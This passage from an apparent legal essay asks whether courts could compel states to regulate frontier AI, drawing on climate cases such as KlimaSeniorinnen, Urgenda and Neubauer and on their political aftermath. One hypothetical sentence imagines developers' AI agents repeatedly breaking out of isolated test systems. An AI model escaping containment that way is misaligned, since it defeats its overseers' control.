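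For a court today, the call mainly confirms that the agreement does not exist. The Next Web notes that more than 200 prominent people asked governments in September 2025 to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, and that a year later governments still had not agreed. Türk was addressing the Human Rights Council, which cannot bind states. The association can cite his speech as respected testimony to the danger, but the government can also cite it as evidence that states have yet to accept any limit.

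### No framework or a weak one

The lack of an agreed level of safety matters much less if the association claims that the state has no framework at all. Strasbourg case law already requires a legislative and administrative framework for dangerous activities, and the Court repeated in § 538 of KlimaSeniorinnen that the rules must fit the activity's specific features and level of risk. A judge can tell from the statutes whether anyone must assess a frontier model before its release, whether any authority supervises its developer, and whether the law requires safeguards.

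General laws would probably not be enough to answer this claim. A law against biological weapons punishes the person who makes one, but it does not require an AI developer to find out whether its model would help someone do so. A government might reply that the threat of punishment deters attackers, and that the law addresses the danger once it becomes real. This argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, but it does not cover a system that causes unintended harm. The claim would be strongest in a country that relies entirely on general laws and voluntary cooperation.

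If a state has specific rules, the association needs a standard by which to show that they are too weak. In an EU country, it might argue that the AI Act should require a public authority to approve each frontier model before release. No treaty requires this, states have not promised it, and the Court said in KlimaSeniorinnen that its task is not to decide exactly what a state should have done. A judge who accepted the argument would be choosing a regulatory system. The judge could still check whether the authorities had exercised due diligence and considered the competing interests, which § 538 also allows.

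An intermediate claim would be that the state has rules but has never said how much risk it accepts. This resembles the Swiss failure to quantify emissions, and governments do set such levels for other dangers. Dutch law aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind a dyke faces more than a one in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year. Engineers can use that figure to calculate how strong each dyke must be. A court could ask a government to state its aim for AI and let the government choose the figure, but nobody can yet calculate whether a given set of safeguards would meet it. Experts disagree widely about the most serious dangers, so the government might publish a number that neither it nor the judge could use.

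A court can more safely judge a regulatory framework by the framework's own aims. Switzerland had missed its statutory emissions target for 2020, so the judges could see that its policy had failed without setting a standard themselves. If an AI law requires developers to keep test systems isolated, and their agents repeatedly break out while the regulator does nothing, the association could use the same kind of evidence. But it would have to wait for those failures to happen, and it could complain only about dangers the legislature had already decided to regulate.

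## What a court order can change, and how fast

If the association that sues over frontier AI persuades a judge that its state is in breach, the judge still has to choose an order. A mild order leaves politicians free and is easy to defend, but they can also do very little about it. A strict order is harder to evade, and it takes decisions away from the people whom voters elected. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are these:

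| Order | What elected bodies still decide | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration that the state is in breach | Everything, including when to respond | A supervisor or a later court asks what has changed |
| A duty to assess the risk and publish the result | What to do about the findings | Read the assessment and see whether it covers what the court listed |
| A deadline to legislate | The content of the law, above any minimum the court sets | Compare the statute and its date with the judgment |
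| A numerical target | How to reach the number | Measure the result, if everyone accepts the method |
| A ban | Whether to lift it by a new law, where the constitution allows that | See whether the activity has stopped |

The association wants only a declaration, but a Belgian climate case shows why claimants often return to court for a stronger remedy. In 2021 a Brussels court found that the federal state and the three regions had breached their duty of care, but it refused to set emissions targets because of the separation of powers. The claimants appealed, and in 2023 the appeal court ordered a steeper cut in emissions by 2030. Eckes and colleagues report the court's reasoning that judges stay within their role if they enforce only the minimum that international norms require or that scientists and politicians agree on.

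A duty to assess can have a much larger effect than its place in the table suggests when the activity needs a permit. A Kenyan tribunal set aside the licence for what would have been the country's first coal-fired power plant because the authority had not properly involved the public. The tribunal took no view on coal, but the company could not build without the licence. Where AI developers need no licence, the same duty would produce only a report, and the government would not have to act on it.

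When German judges set parliament a deadline, they have sometimes also specified what happens if parliament misses it. In 1998 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the state underpaid civil servants with three or more children. It gave parliament until the end of 1999 to fix this and set the supplement that would apply if parliament did nothing. The court could do this because it could estimate the cost of a child from existing welfare rates. No comparable figure exists for the safety of an AI model, so a court that set a deadline for an AI law would have much less basis for setting a default rule.

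### The Dutch order to cut emissions by 25%

In November 2012, Urgenda, a Dutch environmental organisation, asked the prime minister to cut emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The government refused, and in June 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%. An appeal court upheld the order in October 2018, and the Supreme Court did the same on 20 December 2019, less than two weeks before the target year began.

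In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), one of the State's two separation-of-powers objections was that the order amounted to an order to legislate, which Dutch courts may not give. The Dutch Supreme Court examined the reasons for that rule (§§ 8.2.3–8.2.5). One is that parliament decides whether a particular law is desirable. The other is that a judgment binds only the parties, whereas a statute binds everybody, so a judge who dictated a statute would indirectly bind people who were not parties to the case. Both reasons apply only when a judge prescribes the content of a law. A court may therefore declare that the absence of a law is unlawful, or order the State to reach a goal, provided that parliament chooses the means.

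The State's second objection was that emissions policy is a political matter. The judges agreed that government and parliament have wide discretion, but held that courts decide whether both have stayed within the law (§ 8.3.2). They also held that a court must show restraint where the relevant international agreements are not binding, and may then find a duty only in "clear-cut cases" (§ 6.6).

Whether the case was clear-cut depends on the origin of the 25%. The judges relied on four facts:

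1. In 2007 the IPCC published a scenario with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, in which developed countries cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020.
2. Climate conferences endorsed that range repeatedly between 2010 and 2015.
3. The Dutch government had itself aimed for 30% until 2011, when it lowered its aim to the 20% agreed for the EU as a whole.
4. The government's later targets were 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. Extending the same line back to 2020 gives 28%.

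The reasoning is weakest where it moves from developed countries as a group to one country. The IPCC's range applied to the whole group, so some countries could do less if others did more. The judges answered that the climate treaties make each state responsible for its own part, and that the Netherlands, with very high emissions per person, had not explained why it should do less than the average (§§ 7.3.2–7.3.5). This is a reasonable basis for requiring the state to justify doing less, but it is less convincing as proof that 25% was the legal minimum for the Netherlands.

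As a deadline approaches, ordering a result also becomes harder to distinguish from ordering a law. In 2015 the government could have reached 25% in many ways. By the end of 2019 very few measures could still cut emissions within a year, and closing coal plants was the obvious one. But the government was largely responsible for its lack of options. The 2015 order took effect despite the appeal, and the government took no measures to carry it out until 2019, according to *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* (Mayer, 2023).

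The Urgenda order left the choice of means to politicians. The Dutch government then took three main measures. It made the owner of the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam close it in December 2019 instead of at the end of 2024, added money to a renewable energy subsidy, and extended a waste tax to imported waste. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* notes that parliament also capped the output of the remaining coal plants in July 2021. The cap applied from 2022, and the government lifted it that June, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe.

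### Did the order reduce Dutch emissions?

In 2019 Dutch emissions were 18% below the 1990 level, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Greenhouse gas emissions 3 percent down in 2019*. In 2020 they fell by another 16 million tonnes, to 25.5% below the 1990 level, so the state met the Urgenda target. Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022) attributes nearly 9 million tonnes of that fall to power stations, which burned less coal, and 4.5 million to transport, because people stayed at home during the pandemic. Mild weather cut heating emissions by about 1.5 million more.

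Sources disagree about how much the pandemic helped the Netherlands meet its emissions target. During 2020 the government's environmental research institute, PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (2020), expected the state to meet the target only if COVID-19 had a large effect, the winter was mild and power stations produced little. DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands reaches climate target, but luck played a major role* (2022) calls the pandemic's effect limited and gives more weight to coal and the weather. The breakdown by sector supports the second account, at least for the largest part of the fall in emissions. But power stations burned less coal mainly because gas was unusually cheap and emission permits had become more expensive, neither of which was due to the court.

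To measure the order's effect, Mayer estimated what would have happened without it. The three measures reduced Dutch emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the 1990 level. Nearly all of this came from closing the Hemweg plant. The closure reduced emissions by less than one might expect, because a similar plant that stayed open halved its emissions that year anyway. Imported electricity replaced Hemweg's, and some British waste that Dutch incinerators would have burned went to landfill, where it gives off methane. Including these effects abroad, Mayer concludes that the measures will slightly increase global emissions, by 0.3 million tonnes over ten years.

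On the same figures, though, the measures may have decided whether the state complied. The target allowed 165.4 million tonnes and the country emitted 164.3 million. Without the measures it would have emitted about 165.6 million and narrowly missed the target. Nobody can be confident of this, because the uncertainty in the national inventory is several times larger than the margin. The first official estimate for 2020 was a cut of 24.5%, and Mayer puts the chance that the true cut reached 25% at 69%. The courts had never specified how to count emissions, so the government chose the method it already used for its reports to the United Nations. Although a numerical target seems the easiest kind of order to check, it took three estimates and 14 months after the deadline to establish that the state had probably complied.

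The state missed the target by a tenth of a percentage point in 2021 but met it comfortably in 2022, when emissions were 32% below 1990 levels (NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023)). Consumers used less gas in 2022, when prices were extremely high. International IDEA's statement that the country stopped meeting the target after 2020 is correct for 2021 but not for 2022.

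Mayer concludes that judges should leave targets to politicians, since a short deadline encourages hasty measures that move emissions across a border. But the Dutch record mainly shows what a target achieves when a government waits until the last moment. A government that had started in 2015 would have had more than five years and better measures to choose from. The direct effect was still small, which should worry anyone who expects a court order to solve the underlying problem. Indirect effects are harder to judge. International IDEA thinks the case increased the pressure to carry out the 2019 Climate Act, while Mayer thinks ineffective measures may have reduced support for climate policy, but neither can show what Dutch politics would have looked like without the case.

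### The German deadline for targets after 2030

Germany's 2019 climate statute required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030. For later years it required only that the government set annual limits once, in 2025. Young people, among others, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which published its decision on 29 April 2021. According to its summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the court found that parliament had not violated its duty to protect people from climate change. The state had a strategy that aimed at climate neutrality, and parliament had wide leeway. The complainants won on a different argument, which ran as follows:

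1. The constitution obliges the state to take climate action, and parliament had defined the goal in the statute as the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement.
2. That limit leaves a finite amount of carbon dioxide to emit, so each tonne emitted now leaves less for later.
3. Almost everything people do still causes emissions. A law that allows large emissions until 2030 therefore threatens drastic restrictions on freedom afterwards.
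4. Parliament must spread that burden fairly over time, and this requires a plan that looks far enough ahead for people and industry to adapt.
5. The statute contained no such plan.

The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to specify how the targets would continue after 2030, but did not say what the targets should be.

This reasoning reduces the conflict with democracy because it starts from a goal that parliament had set. In its full decision, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that parliament could redefine that goal, but only through a transparent process. Until then, the judges would hold parliament to it. A majority that wanted to abandon the Paris limit would have to do so publicly and face the voters, and the constitution would still limit how far it could go.

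The court also refused to treat a government advisory council's estimate of Germany's remaining carbon budget as an exact limit, though it said parliament had to take the estimate into account. The council had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The statute allowed a little over 6 billion by 2030, which left almost nothing for the years after. But the council's figure depended on a global budget that the IPCC itself regarded as very uncertain. For a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, the global budget was 420 billion tonnes from 2018, and uncertainty about how the climate responds could raise or lower it by 400 billion. Dividing the budget among countries required a further choice. The court also held that parliament must consider even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, if they are sufficiently reliable.

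That last point helps the association, because evidence about AI is of this kind at best. But the German court applied the duty to a specific environmental article of the constitution, and still found that parliament had complied with it.

International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* records that German ministers welcomed the ruling and promised a new law. The Bundestag passed it on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the court published its decision. The law raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The judges had not found the 55% target unconstitutional, so parliament went further than the ruling required.

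The approaching federal election, three months away, also added pressure, as did a stricter EU target, just agreed, that would eventually have forced Germany to revise its law. The ruling is probably why Germany acted so quickly, and it is certainly why the law now covers the years after 2030. Its effect on emissions is much harder to identify. Germany had met its 40% target for 2020 because of pandemic restrictions, according to *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*. Emissions rose again in 2021, then fell to about 48% below the 1990 level by 2024, helped by more renewable power but also by expensive gas and weak industrial output. Parliament also loosened the statute in 2024, so ministries no longer had to present an emergency programme when their sector missed its annual limit.

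### Platforms in Brazil and deepfakes in India

Courts have also responded to legislative inaction on digital technology. A 2014 Brazilian law made internet platforms liable for users' posts only if the platform ignored a court order to remove them. Brazil's Congress worked for years on a bill with stricter duties, but it stalled in the lower house in 2023. On 26 June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court held 8 to 3 that the rule was partly unconstitutional because it no longer sufficiently protected fundamental rights.

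The court then wrote its own rules, to apply until Congress passes a law, which the judges urged it to do. A platform can now be liable if it ignores a user's complaint about most kinds of illegal content. For the most serious kinds, such as child sexual abuse material and incitement to terrorism, it must act without waiting for a complaint, and is liable if it fails systematically. Liability for defamation still requires a court order.

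The Brazilian court went further than the European courts did in any of their climate orders. It decided which content falls under which rule, a question the Dutch Supreme Court would have left to parliament. This was easier because the judges had an existing statute to set aside and already had rough guidance from ordinary liability law on what happens when someone ignores a known harm. A court that found no statute on frontier AI would have to invent far more. Brazil's Congress can still legislate, but the court could strike down a new law that restored the old rule.

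The Delhi High Court took a milder approach. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, and Rajat Sharma, a journalist, filed separate petitions asking for rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. In November 2024 the court told the government to name the members of a committee on the subject. It asked the committee to study foreign laws, hear from platforms and victims, and report within three months, but the committee needed longer. In February 2026 the government issued rules that require labels on AI-generated content and much faster removal of illegal material.

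The Indian order is close to the second option in the table, because the judges made the government study the problem but let it decide the rules. Deepfakes of film stars had caused public anger since 2023, and the government had already warned platforms about them, so the judges deserve only part of the credit for the result. Still, because of the petitions, officials had to explain their progress in court, which is about as much as a court can achieve without choosing a policy.

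Both cases concerned harm that had already happened to identifiable people. There is no well-known suit against a state for failing to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the best-known cases about harm from AI have been against companies. The association's claim would be new in most courts, so a judge would have to borrow from cases like these.

### How far AI moves during a lawsuit

KlimaSeniorinnen took about 88 months, from the first request in November 2016 to the judgment in April 2024. To see what such a delay might mean for AI, one needs a measure of how fast AI changes. A common one is the length of task that a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for the same task. The developer Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), wrote that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate 88 months would hold 22 doublings:

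| Procedure | Months | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| KlimaSeniorinnen, first request to judgment | 88 | 22 |
| Urgenda, first letter to Supreme Court | 85 | 21 |
| Urgenda, first letter to first ruling | 31 | about 8 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | about 10 |
| A one-year case in a national court | 12 | 3 |

Twenty-two doublings would multiply the starting task length by about 4.2 million, so a system that could do one hour of work at the first request could do some 2,000 years of full-time work by the judgment. This is arithmetic rather than a forecast, since the trend may not continue that long and it is unclear what a task of that length would be. Three doublings, over a one-year case, are more plausible. The judge would hear evidence about systems that can do one hour of work, but by the time of the ruling they could do eight hours, or a full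 working day.

Other measurements change the numbers but not the general point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean 30 doublings over the length of the Swiss case. It gave 196 days for the period since 2019, or about 14 doublings. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated about four months, using a stricter test of success. METR warned that same month that its tasks cannot reliably measure systems that manage more than 16 hours of work, so the current pace is less certain than any of these figures suggests. Danger also depends on what a system can do and who controls it, so longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger.

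A court can decide a climate case in about a year. The Climate Litigation Database's *Neubauer, et al. v. Germany* dates the young people's complaint to February 2020 and the decision to March 2021. But they could go straight to the constitutional court, which most claimants elsewhere cannot do, and the first of the complaints decided with theirs had reached the court in November 2018. Governments can also be slow to act on a judgment. The Dutch government took almost four years after the first ruling to adopt its first measures, longer than the whole German case.

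### Slow courts, slow parliaments and interim measures

Judge Eicke's warning that litigation delays policy seems stronger for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but legislatures are slow too. The EU's AI Act took longer than the first round of *Urgenda*, and negotiators had to add most of its rules on general-purpose models because ChatGPT came out a year and a half after the Commission's proposal. International IDEA argues that without a legal duty, governments can weaken or postpone climate commitments as elections come and go. A critic may reply that elections are supposed to change policy. Still, parliaments are usually slow because they disagree or have other priorities. In an emergency they can pass a law in days, as the British Parliament did for the pandemic in March 2020, while a court has to hear both sides however urgent the matter is.

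Delay harms some court orders much more than others. Suppose a court ordered a state in 2024 to regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model might now fall below the threshold. An order requiring a public body to test the most capable models and publish its findings would still make sense after models had improved many times over, because it applies to whichever models are most capable at the time. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a similar problem with legislation in its *Guiding principles* (2021), accepting that fixing rules in a statute can harm the protection of rights where knowledge changes constantly. But procedural duties can also become outdated. A test that revealed a model's dangerous abilities in 2024 may miss those of its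 successor, and an agency can keep publishing reports that are no longer needed.

Supporters of early review also point out that a court cannot help anyone after an irreversible catastrophe. This is a strong reason not to make claimants wait for the first victims, but it doesn't show that an early order will be a good one, because a judge who acts before the harm also acts before most of the evidence is available. The argument therefore gives more support to orders that would produce evidence than to orders that rely on evidence no one has yet.

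Courts usually deal with urgency through interim measures, which are orders that apply while a case is pending. The Strasbourg Court issues them when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, most often to stop a deportation. The International Court of Justice has also used them against a dangerous technology. In May 1973 Australia asked it to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests over the Pacific. Six weeks later the court indicated that France should avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australian territory. France, which denied that the court had jurisdiction, tested again that summer. The case shows that judges can act quickly enough, but that a state may ignore them if it thinks its security is at stake.

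A more basic problem for the AI association is that interim measures normally preserve the existing situation until judgment, for example by keeping a person in the country or a forest standing. If the complaint is that no rules exist, such a measure would only preserve their absence. A judge would instead have to order something new, such as a temporary halt to a model's release, which would grant more in the first month than the association ultimately seeks.

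German judges decide on interim orders by comparing the consequences of refusing the order if the claim later succeeds with those of granting it if the claim later fails. If the claimant alleges the end of humanity, refusing the order always looks worse. The comparison works only if the judge first asks for a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, as the German court did in the particle collider case. A modest interim order would be easier to justify. The judge could require the government to ask developers for their test results, or to preserve the records of an incident that the case will depend on. Neither order would stop anyone's work, and both would lose their value if they came two years later.

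### States with and without frontier developers

The effect of a court order also depends on where it applies. A court in the United States or China could in principle affect the training of a model, but American federal courts would probably dismiss the claim because they could not redress the harm, as in *Juliana*, and Chinese courts do not review national policy in this way. The courts most open to such claims are in European states, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate, so a judgment against Portugal, for example, would not quickly change what a laboratory in California does.

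In its climate ruling, the German court rejected the excuse that other states emit too, as the Strasbourg Court later did, and added that Germany must also seek international solutions. This reasoning applies only partly to AI, because every cut in emissions helps a little wherever it happens, while strict training rules in a small country where nobody trains frontier models might not reduce the risk of losing control of a system at all.

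Such a state can still do a lot to reduce its own exposure. It can regulate which systems companies offer to its hospitals and power grids, make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders, and prepare for an outbreak. In climate law this would be adaptation, which courts have begun to order. In January 2026 a Dutch court ordered the State to draw up and carry out an adaptation plan by 2030 that includes Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands (Houthoff's *Rechtbank verplicht Staat tot scherpere emissiedoelen en klimaatadaptatieplan voor Bonaire*). An order to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would work the same way wherever the developer was. It would do less against a system that nobody controls, though better protection of essential computers would still help.

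A few states without a leading AI developer can still influence AI development through export licences. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether to license their export. A court could ask whether the government considers the risks of frontier AI when it grants a licence. As in the case about the Kenyan power plant, the duty to assess risks would apply to a specific decision, although the government would certainly argue that export controls are a matter of foreign policy.

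The United Kingdom is the main exception in Europe because Google DeepMind is based there. A British law could require tests during training, before anyone releases a model. An order that led to such a law would matter far more than the same order against a state with no developer. But the company's American parent could still train the model in another country, and the British government could then only decide whether to allow its sale.

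## The political reaction in Switzerland and the United Kingdom

A court cannot force a government to obey, so a judgment on state inaction changes policy only if politicians carry it out. Nine weeks after KlimaSeniorinnen, both houses of the Swiss parliament had declared that Switzerland was already doing enough. In the United Kingdom, which was not a party to the case, critics of the Strasbourg Court added the judgment to their older complaints. Many of these critics concluded from such reactions that judges who decide cases like KlimaSeniorinnen will lose the authority they need in other cases.

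### Two declarations in Bern

On 5 June 2024 the Council of States, the upper house, adopted a declaration by 31 votes to 11. Graham (2024), in *Swiss upper house of parliament slams European climate ruling*, reported that the declaration criticised "judicial activism" and stated that there was "no reason to take further action", on the grounds that Swiss climate policy already met the judgment's requirements. The National Council, the lower house, followed on 12 June with its own declaration, adopted by 111 votes to 72, with 10 abstentions. *National Council sees Swiss democracy disregarded in climate ruling* (The Swiss Times, 2024) gives its title as "Effective protection of fundamental rights by international courts instead of judicial activism".

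Both declarations claimed that the Court had gone too far in developing the law and had disregarded Swiss democracy, but that Switzerland had complied anyway. Philipp Matthias Bregy, who spoke for the majority of the lower house's legal committee, relied on the claim of compliance. He pointed to the revised CO2 Act and to an electricity law that voters had approved three days earlier, and he denied that the declaration was about refusing to recognise an international court. A state that claims to have complied with a judgment still accepts that it had to comply, so parliament could condemn the ruling without breaking with the Convention.

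Other members went further. Simone Gianini of the Liberals said the Court had violated the separation of powers by creating a new human right. Barbara Steinemann of the right-wing Swiss People's Party called the ruling politically motivated. Hans-Peter Portmann, also a Liberal, worried that it might open Swiss courts to suits in the general interest.

Most of the votes came from the right and centre, but one of the clearest critics was Daniel Jositsch, a Social Democrat in the upper house. Swissinfo's *Justice minister warns over Swiss parliament protest against climate ruling* summarises an interview in which he said that the Court had developed the Convention on its own for years and so had taken on the role of legislator. He thought such rulings weakened international courts by making people less willing to accept them.

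The judgment's defenders also invoked the separation of powers. Beat Flach, a Green Liberal who spoke for the committee's minority, argued that this principle was why parliament should respect the ruling. He said that Switzerland has no constitutional court that could have heard such a complaint, so the applicants could only go to Strasbourg. Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat, called democracy and human rights complementary and said that the only activists in the affair were the members of parliament. Aline Trede of the Greens said that the Court's decision had democratic legitimacy and that the debate was damaging parliament itself.

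Justice minister Beat Jans had warned before either vote that Switzerland should not join the countries that fail to carry out the Court's decisions. The KlimaSeniorinnen association called the lower house's declaration an attack on the heart of the European human rights system.

Jositsch was right that a parliament may criticise a court. The declarations were not binding and only set out what the government should report to the Council of Europe. A conflict between powers would begin if Switzerland refused to carry out the judgment, since Article 46 of the Convention obliges states to abide by final judgments against them. Flach was right about that obligation, though a critic can answer that the Swiss chose not to have a constitutional court.

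### The government's position

Members of the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, had taken different public positions. Jans had warned against the declarations, while the environment minister had said the ruling was hard to reconcile with direct democracy. On 28 August 2024 the government agreed on a common position, which the International Commission of Jurists' *Switzerland* (2024) sets out. Switzerland would remain in the Council of Europe and the Convention system. But the government shared parliament's criticism of the Court's interpretation and considered the judgment's climate requirements already met. It said the Court had not fully taken account of the newest Swiss laws. It also rejected a broader right for associations to sue over climate change, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*.

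The point about new laws was fair, because parliament had adopted the revised CO2 Act, with its 2030 target, too late for the Court to consider it. But as International IDEA notes, parliament had passed the main laws before the judgment, so they cannot count as a response to it. They also contained no carbon budget.

The government's position on associations is harder to defend. A government that accepts the unanimous finding on access to a court has to explain how the next group with a similar complaint would get a hearing, though it does not have to give every association a right to sue over climate change.

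The International Commission of Jurists, which had intervened in the case, called the government's position "misguided at best" and feared it would encourage other states to comply selectively. Its Swiss section had already written to the government in June, urging it to reject the lower house's declaration. The fear was reasonable, but a state that thinks it has complied may ask the Committee of Ministers to close the case, so the government's position is weaker evidence of defiance than its conduct after the Committee disagreed.

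Calls for Switzerland to leave the Convention continued an older project of the Swiss People's Party and failed to win a majority, according to Heri's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025). In 2018, two-thirds of Swiss voters had rejected the party's initiative to put the national constitution above international treaties. But Heri also reports that the government endorsed a parliamentary proposal to bind the Court to a textual, originalist reading of the Convention.

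That proposal would affect far more than climate cases. In 1981, for example, the Court relied on changed attitudes in Europe when it ruled against Northern Ireland's criminal penalties for sex between men. Judges bound to what the drafters meant in 1950 could hardly have done so. The proposal is also unlikely to succeed, since every state in the system would have to ratify an amendment. The Swiss government could therefore support it at home without much risk that it would take effect.

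### What the Committee of Ministers decided

After a judgment, a state tells the Committee of Ministers either what it will do, in an action plan, or that it has finished, in an action report. Switzerland sent an action report on 9 October 2024. According to *Watch this space, Take 2*, by the international lawyer Başak Çalı in EJIL: Talk!, Switzerland said it would halve its emissions by 2030 and pay for reductions abroad to make up any shortfall. It repeated its argument that there is no agreed method for setting a carbon budget. It added that it had argued for fixed national targets during the climate negotiations, but other states had not agreed.

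Switzerland added up the emissions that its existing targets would allow and presented the total as an implicit budget. *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen-Judgement* (2025), by KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland, puts the total at 620 million tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2021 to 2050. It reports that Switzerland itself equated this with 0.33% of what the world could still emit for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is three times an equal share per person. The comparison is rough because carbon budgets usually count only carbon dioxide, while the Swiss total includes other gases.

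The objection to this method applies whichever principle of fairness one prefers. Switzerland had added up what it intended to emit and treated the total as its budget, without first deciding what share of the global limit it could justify.

On 6 March 2025, the Committee first examined how Switzerland was carrying out the European Court of Human Rights' judgment. It "noted with interest" that new laws had filled the gaps in Swiss legislation. It also recorded that Switzerland had paid the association's costs on time and that the association had not asked the Swiss courts to reopen its case. But it asked Switzerland to show that its method "relies on a quantification, through a carbon budget or otherwise", of national emission limits.

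Greenpeace claimed that the Committee had agreed with the applicants that Switzerland was doing too little for the 1.5°C goal, but the text contains no such finding. Heri is more accurate in saying that the Committee rejected the claim that Switzerland had finished. Pranav Ganesan gave the most exact reading in a comment below Çalı's article, comparing the Committee to a teacher who refuses an answer because the student has not shown the working. Ganesan pointed out that Switzerland could then submit the same figure again with a better explanation.

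On 17 September 2025, in its second decision on the European Court of Human Rights' judgment, the Committee "strongly welcomed" the Swiss framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It closed its examination of adaptation and of procedural safeguards, which had not been part of the violation. It invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent body to monitor climate policy, and to ensure that its courts had the means to hear climate cases. It kept the case open for another review in 2026.

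Commentators have read this decision in opposite ways. The UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court's climate change judgment* (2025) reports that Corina Heri, Charlotte Blattner and Tobias Cadalbert criticised the Committee for concluding that Switzerland had effectively complied. The applicants headlined their press release "insufficient", and International IDEA also wrote that the Committee had found implementation insufficient. The decision uses neither description. The Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026) explains that the Committee adopts a final resolution when it is satisfied that a state has taken every necessary measure, and it adopted none here. But the critics are right that the Committee gave way on the carbon budget. KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland concede that it "did not further insist" on one.

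The Committee's reason for giving way supports Eicke's doubt about its technical capacity. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* summarises the notes accompanying the September decision, according to which the Committee was not in a position to decide how to calculate a national budget. The Committee then left Switzerland to answer a question that the Court had left to them both.

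The association sent this communication in February 2026 to raise a different problem. On 30 October 2025 Reto Burkard, the head of climate policy at the federal environment office, had told a conference in Bern that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets, "and massively so". Projects abroad were supposed to provide 34 million tonnes of reductions, a third of the planned total. By then two projects, in Thailand and Ghana, had delivered 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04% of that amount. Burkard mainly blamed parliament and said his office had always made clear that the domestic measures would not be enough to halve emissions.

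Burkard's remarks damage the two declarations more than anything the applicants argued. Parliament said in June 2024 that Swiss policy met the judgment's requirements, one of which is to apply measures that can achieve the national targets. Burkard, the official in charge of the policy, later said that the measures could not achieve them.

On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not create an independent climate council. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, call this part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. In Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the applicants demanded a tougher line. The Committee had asked Switzerland only to consider such a council, so it was free to decline after considering it. But the refusal left open who, apart from the government, would notice if policy went off course.

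The Committee published its third and latest decision on 4 December 2026. Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz* reports that the Committee saw a risk of Switzerland missing its 2030 target under present plans and asked how the authorities would reach it. The Committee welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had commissioned, and asked for details on how the country would monitor its policy without a separate body. It will return to the case by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»*. In Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), the applicants say that the Committee gave a clear no when asked whether Switzerland had complied. They are right in the sense that the case remains open, but the Committee's reported wording is milder.

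| Decision | What the Committee accepted | What it still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New laws had filled the gaps up to 2030 | Proof that the policy relies on quantified emission limits |
| September 2025 | Switzerland had quantified its emissions by its own method | Effective implementation; thought about an independent monitoring body; court procedures for climate cases |
| December 2026 | The outside expert report was a useful step | An explanation of how Switzerland will meet its 2030 target and monitor its policy |

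Over these three reviews, the Committee's focus moved from how Switzerland had set its targets to whether it would meet them. The second question is easier for a body of diplomats to judge, because the target is Switzerland's own. It is also very different from what the association sought in court, a steeper cut in emissions.

The Committee can go further by adopting an interim resolution that expresses concern, or by asking the Court to rule that a state has failed to comply. Heri thinks a request to the Court is very unlikely here. The Committee has made such requests only against Azerbaijan and Turkey, over the imprisonment of government critics. Turkey kept Osman Kavala in prison even after the Court ruled against it in 2022.

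In November 2026 the association won the Council of Europe's Prize for Democratic Innovation (Ziegler 2026, *Elderly Swiss women win European prize for landmark climate case*). The Council was honouring the claimants for their contribution to democracy, which the Swiss parliament had accused the Council's court of disregarding. The prize shows how people in Strasbourg see the case, but it is no evidence that Swiss critics have changed their minds.

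### British reactions in 2024

Claire Coutinho, then the Conservative energy secretary, wrote on the day of the judgment that she was concerned by the decision. She said elected politicians were best placed to make climate policy because it affects the economy, energy supply and national security. Three days later, Richard Ekins published his attack on the judgment on Conservative Home, a website for the party's members and supporters. Jonathan Sumption gave his evidence to Parliament in May.

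Ekins and Sumption were already critical of the Strasbourg court before its climate judgment. Ekins had for years led a project at the think tank Policy Exchange that criticises judges for taking over political decisions. In September 2023, seven months before the judgment, Sumption argued in *The Spectator* for leaving the Convention. They may both be right about the case, but their reaction is poor evidence that the Court lost any supporters because of it.

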